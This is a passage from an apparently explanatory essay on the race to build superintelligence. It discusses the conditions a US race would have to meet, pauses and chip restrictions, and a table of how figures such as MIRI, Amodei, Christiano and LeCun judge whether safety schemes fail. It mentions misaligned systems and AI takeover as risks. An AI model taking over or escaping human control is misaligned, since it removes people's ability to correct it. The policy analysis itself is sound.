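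When countries compete, building first would have to achieve much more. Barnett and Scher list what the United States would need to do if it raced for superintelligence and control over everyone else's AI. It would have to keep its lead, prevent dangerous AI from spreading to terrorists, avoid war, avoid building a misaligned system, turn its advantage into a decisive one and keep its own leaders from seizing power. The plan needs all of these to succeed, so one failure could ruin it. A plan to win the race safely therefore has the same weakness that step 3 attributes to safety schemes.

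A country with a lead can also slow down for a while without losing it. MIRI estimates that the United States leads by about six months, several times as long as Anthropic's delay. Amodei wants to protect the lead by restricting China's access to advanced chips and chipmaking equipment and by preventing model theft, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, a wider gap can make it easier for the leader to pause, but it can also leave the other state racing to catch up. Restrictions on chips might make China less willing to cooperate, although Amodei also wants international coordination on safety. In September, the United States and China took a first step toward coordination by agreeing to set up a hotline for AI incidents.

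Fear of rivals is no reason to keep building if all the rivals stop too, so Mowshowitz wants Amodei to say whether he would favour an indefinite pause that included every relevant party. Someone who builds only because others will should say yes and help make such an agreement possible. Amodei has also given two other reasons to build, the benefits of AI and his belief that people can build it safely. Apart from the question of China, these two reasons are what separate him from MIRI.

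The table gives each position's view of the last three steps, with step 3 divided into its two claims.

| Position | Step 3: the scheme is likely to fail | Step 3: nobody can show that it is reliable | Step 4: failure could be catastrophic and irreversible | Step 5: do not build |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement on Superintelligence | Need not accept | Accepts, for now | Accepts | Accepts for superintelligence, until there is consensus and public support |
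| MIRI | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts until the main risks are under control |
| Sanders and Casar | Need not accept | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts permanently for superintelligence, and for other advanced AI until regulations exist |
| Amodei | Rejects, if developers are careful | Accepts in part, and wants more time and outside checks | Accepts | Rejects, but would slow down |
| Altman and Brockman | Accepts as a danger if AI far exceeds people | Wants proof of safeguards at each threshold | Accepts | Accepts only if building would surrender human control |
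| Christiano | About even for a takeover if developers rush | Accepts | Accepts | Would slow down now and perhaps stop |
| LeCun | Rejects for a takeover | Does not think it a reason to stop | Doubts | Rejects |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | Expects failures, but thinks society can contain them | Does not think it a reason to stop | Doubts | Rejects |
| Argument from rivals | Can accept | Can accept | Can accept | Rejects unless rivals also stop |
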